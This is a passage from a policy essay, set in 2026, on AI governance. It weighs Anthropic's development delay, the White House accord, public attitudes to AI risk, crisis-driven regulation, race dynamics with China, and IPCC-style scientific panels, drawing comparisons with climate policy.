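The delay is the best case of a company acting on its own assessment of risk, because no incident explains it. Commercial interest may also have helped. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 per cent of that went on serving paying customers, Világgazdaság reports. The rest paid for training, research and free users, so slower development could raise profits. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before it announced the delay, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. If investors had expected the delay to be very costly, the shares would probably have fallen. But this is weak evidence, because Amodei also called for new regulation that day and investors may have been reacting to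 that or to something else.

Regulation could also help the largest companies. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics say a slowdown could consolidate these companies' power while smaller ones are still trying to catch up. Limits can still work even if a company stands to gain from them, as DuPont did from the ban on CFCs. But a company's support for a limit is poor evidence that the limit will cost it anything.

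The White House accord of 29 September requires less. Six technology companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams, hire outside auditors and have their boards review compliance, but the accord does not require any of them to train or sell fewer models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that Trump described it as "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Visible incidents and public concern probably led to the accord, and it is probably weak because of commercial interest.

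Trump had said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On the day of the accord, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" to convey the technology's promise, though campaigners use the same term for a danger that might justify a ban. He had already heard plenty of alarming language, so rivalry with China and hopes of economic growth explain his refusal better than a lack of such language does.

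Anthropic now wants Congress to act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes its June proposal for mandatory testing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. These duties resemble the planning duties in Britain's Climate Change Act. The proposed power to block risky models is closer to a carbon tax, because it could stop a company from earning money. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a moving cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which would also be costly if a government enforced it.

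### Whether urgent messages help

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information, as some critics worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern overall.

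This is good evidence against the distraction argument, at least for people who read a few headlines. It does not show that alarm makes them willing to give anything up. Government officials also have limited time, so they could still give present harms less attention even if the public worries about both.

Warnings about extinction may not be the best way to reach people. In an Anthropic survey that *Notes from the other existential risk* cites, 64 per cent of people were concerned about job losses and 27 per cent about AI that escapes human control. The essay says the climate movement relied too much on scientific facts and frightening messages, and should have talked earlier about effects on daily life. The climate experiments also give reason to doubt frightening messages, but the alternative messages they tested did little better.

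There is little good data on what people would pay for slower AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security think tank, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The question did not mention any direct expense to respondents. Americans also broadly support climate action, but their support falls when pollsters mention a monthly fee, so the 80 per cent figure probably overstates how many would accept a real loss.

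Economists can calculate how much people should pay to reduce a risk if they treat it consistently with other risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Climate economists justified much higher carbon prices than voters would accept, so a large figure like this does not predict public support.

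### Whether a crisis would bring lasting rules

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules seldom come from foresight alone and more often follow a serious failure. They think a crisis can briefly weaken vetoes, and that governments with treaties and technical staff ready can then act quickly. The outcome depends on whether people see the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has accepted authority to respond, whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main actors' interests align.

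The cases that Wilkinson and colleagues discuss support preparation better than they support waiting for a crisis. Of the three they examine in detail, only the 2008 financial crisis led to international limits on a profitable activity, through the Basel III rules that require banks to hold more capital. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's health service £92 million and led to better national defences, but to few international rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments mostly acted separately. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident, after which governments quickly agreed to notify and assist one another, but those agreements did not require anyone to run fewer reactors.

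The climate record gives further reason for doubt. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to change in proportion to the problem. It explains this with the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and replacement ideas at the same time. By this account, AI policy has plenty of ideas but no large movement.

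The break-in at Hugging Face happened four months after the Chatham House report. By early December it had contributed to pauses, investigations and a voluntary accord, but to no binding international limit. This is a weak test, because the attack killed nobody and did not harm the United States and China equally. A worse accident might have more effect, but it might also lead governments to seize control of AI for their own security, as the 2022 gas shortage led Germany back to coal.

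### How alarm could feed a race

Alarm about AI could intensify the great-power rivalry that Sears described. In 2024 an American commission on relations with China recommended developing AI with human-level abilities through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite this as an example of what security language can justify. They add that a country might attack a rival's data centres if it feared falling permanently behind.

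The effect depends on what people are alarmed about, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 units in a disaster and 200 if a rival won the race. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If one pauses alone, its rival is certain to win but hurries less, so the chance of disaster falls to 6 per cent.

| What leaders believe | Expected loss from racing | Expected loss from pausing alone |
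|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 200 | 260 |
| Disaster is twice as likely | 300 | 320 |
| Disaster is three times as likely | 400 | 380 |
| Disaster is twice as likely and a rival's victory twice as costly | 400 | 520 |

Alarm that is only about accidents eventually makes pausing the better choice, even without an agreement. If the same alarm also convinces leaders that AI will decide who dominates the world, the case for racing becomes stronger. Both countries would be better off in every row if they paused together, and the gain grows with the danger, but each has to trust the other or verify that it has paused.

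Leaders in 2026 heard alarm both about AI and about rival states building it first, sometimes from the same person. Amodei called for slower development in November, but also wrote that stopping is undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That month the United States and nine partners signed a declaration to protect their AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In September, American and Chinese officials had discussed a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not working by mid-November.

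National security arguments can also produce limits that help everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft, which also keeps the models from terrorists. Anthropic's delay included work of this kind. Such measures are easier to agree on because they protect a company's lead as well as the public, so they are little evidence of whether the company would give up that lead.

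China's climate record is a reason not to treat any rival as permanently uncooperative. China resisted binding limits at the 2009 Copenhagen summit, and it now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. But solar panels gave China a major export industry, and an agreement to limit AI would offer it nothing comparable.

### Scientific panels modelled on the IPCC

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The panel reviews existing research and reports yearly. Its reports, much like the IPCC's, are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. A separate group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report, which began after a 2023 summit in Britain.

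An AI panel could repeat the IPCC's success in giving governments an agreed set of facts. The small island states used such facts to win the 1.5°C goal, and Dutch judges used an IPCC range to order emission cuts. These cases are evidence that a scientific panel can influence targets and sometimes laws. The claim that an AI panel could do the same rests on analogy, because it would have nothing like the carbon budget to connect companies' actions to the harm that follows.

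Yearly reports should suit AI better than the IPCC's long cycles, though even a year is a long time at AI's present pace. The UN panel on AI can also publish without governments approving each line, so a country that dislikes a finding can't easily have it deleted. But this also means that governments have not accepted the findings as their own. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against the panel and can ignore its reports.

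Access to evidence may be a bigger problem. IPCC authors can use thousands of published measurements of the air, oceans and ice. AI companies hold most of the data on how their newest models behave and, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, have strong commercial reasons to withhold it. Exxon's forecasts of warming were no better than those of academic scientists, so keeping some of them secret did not prevent the IPCC from reaching the same conclusions. An AI panel without access to company tests could miss a danger altogether. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies with the same kind of access as employees, but this would help only if the evaluators could share what they found.

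Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention to connect scientific advice to binding rules, with a commission of scientists and a separate council for political decisions. They cite the UN climate convention as an example of this kind of treaty, in which governments agree on general aims first and negotiate detailed protocols later. Governments achieved far more with the same approach on the ozone layer than on climate, so the form of the treaty seems to matter less than the cost of compliance. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that AI would give states and companies strong incentives to break their commitments, and that cheating would be hard to detect.
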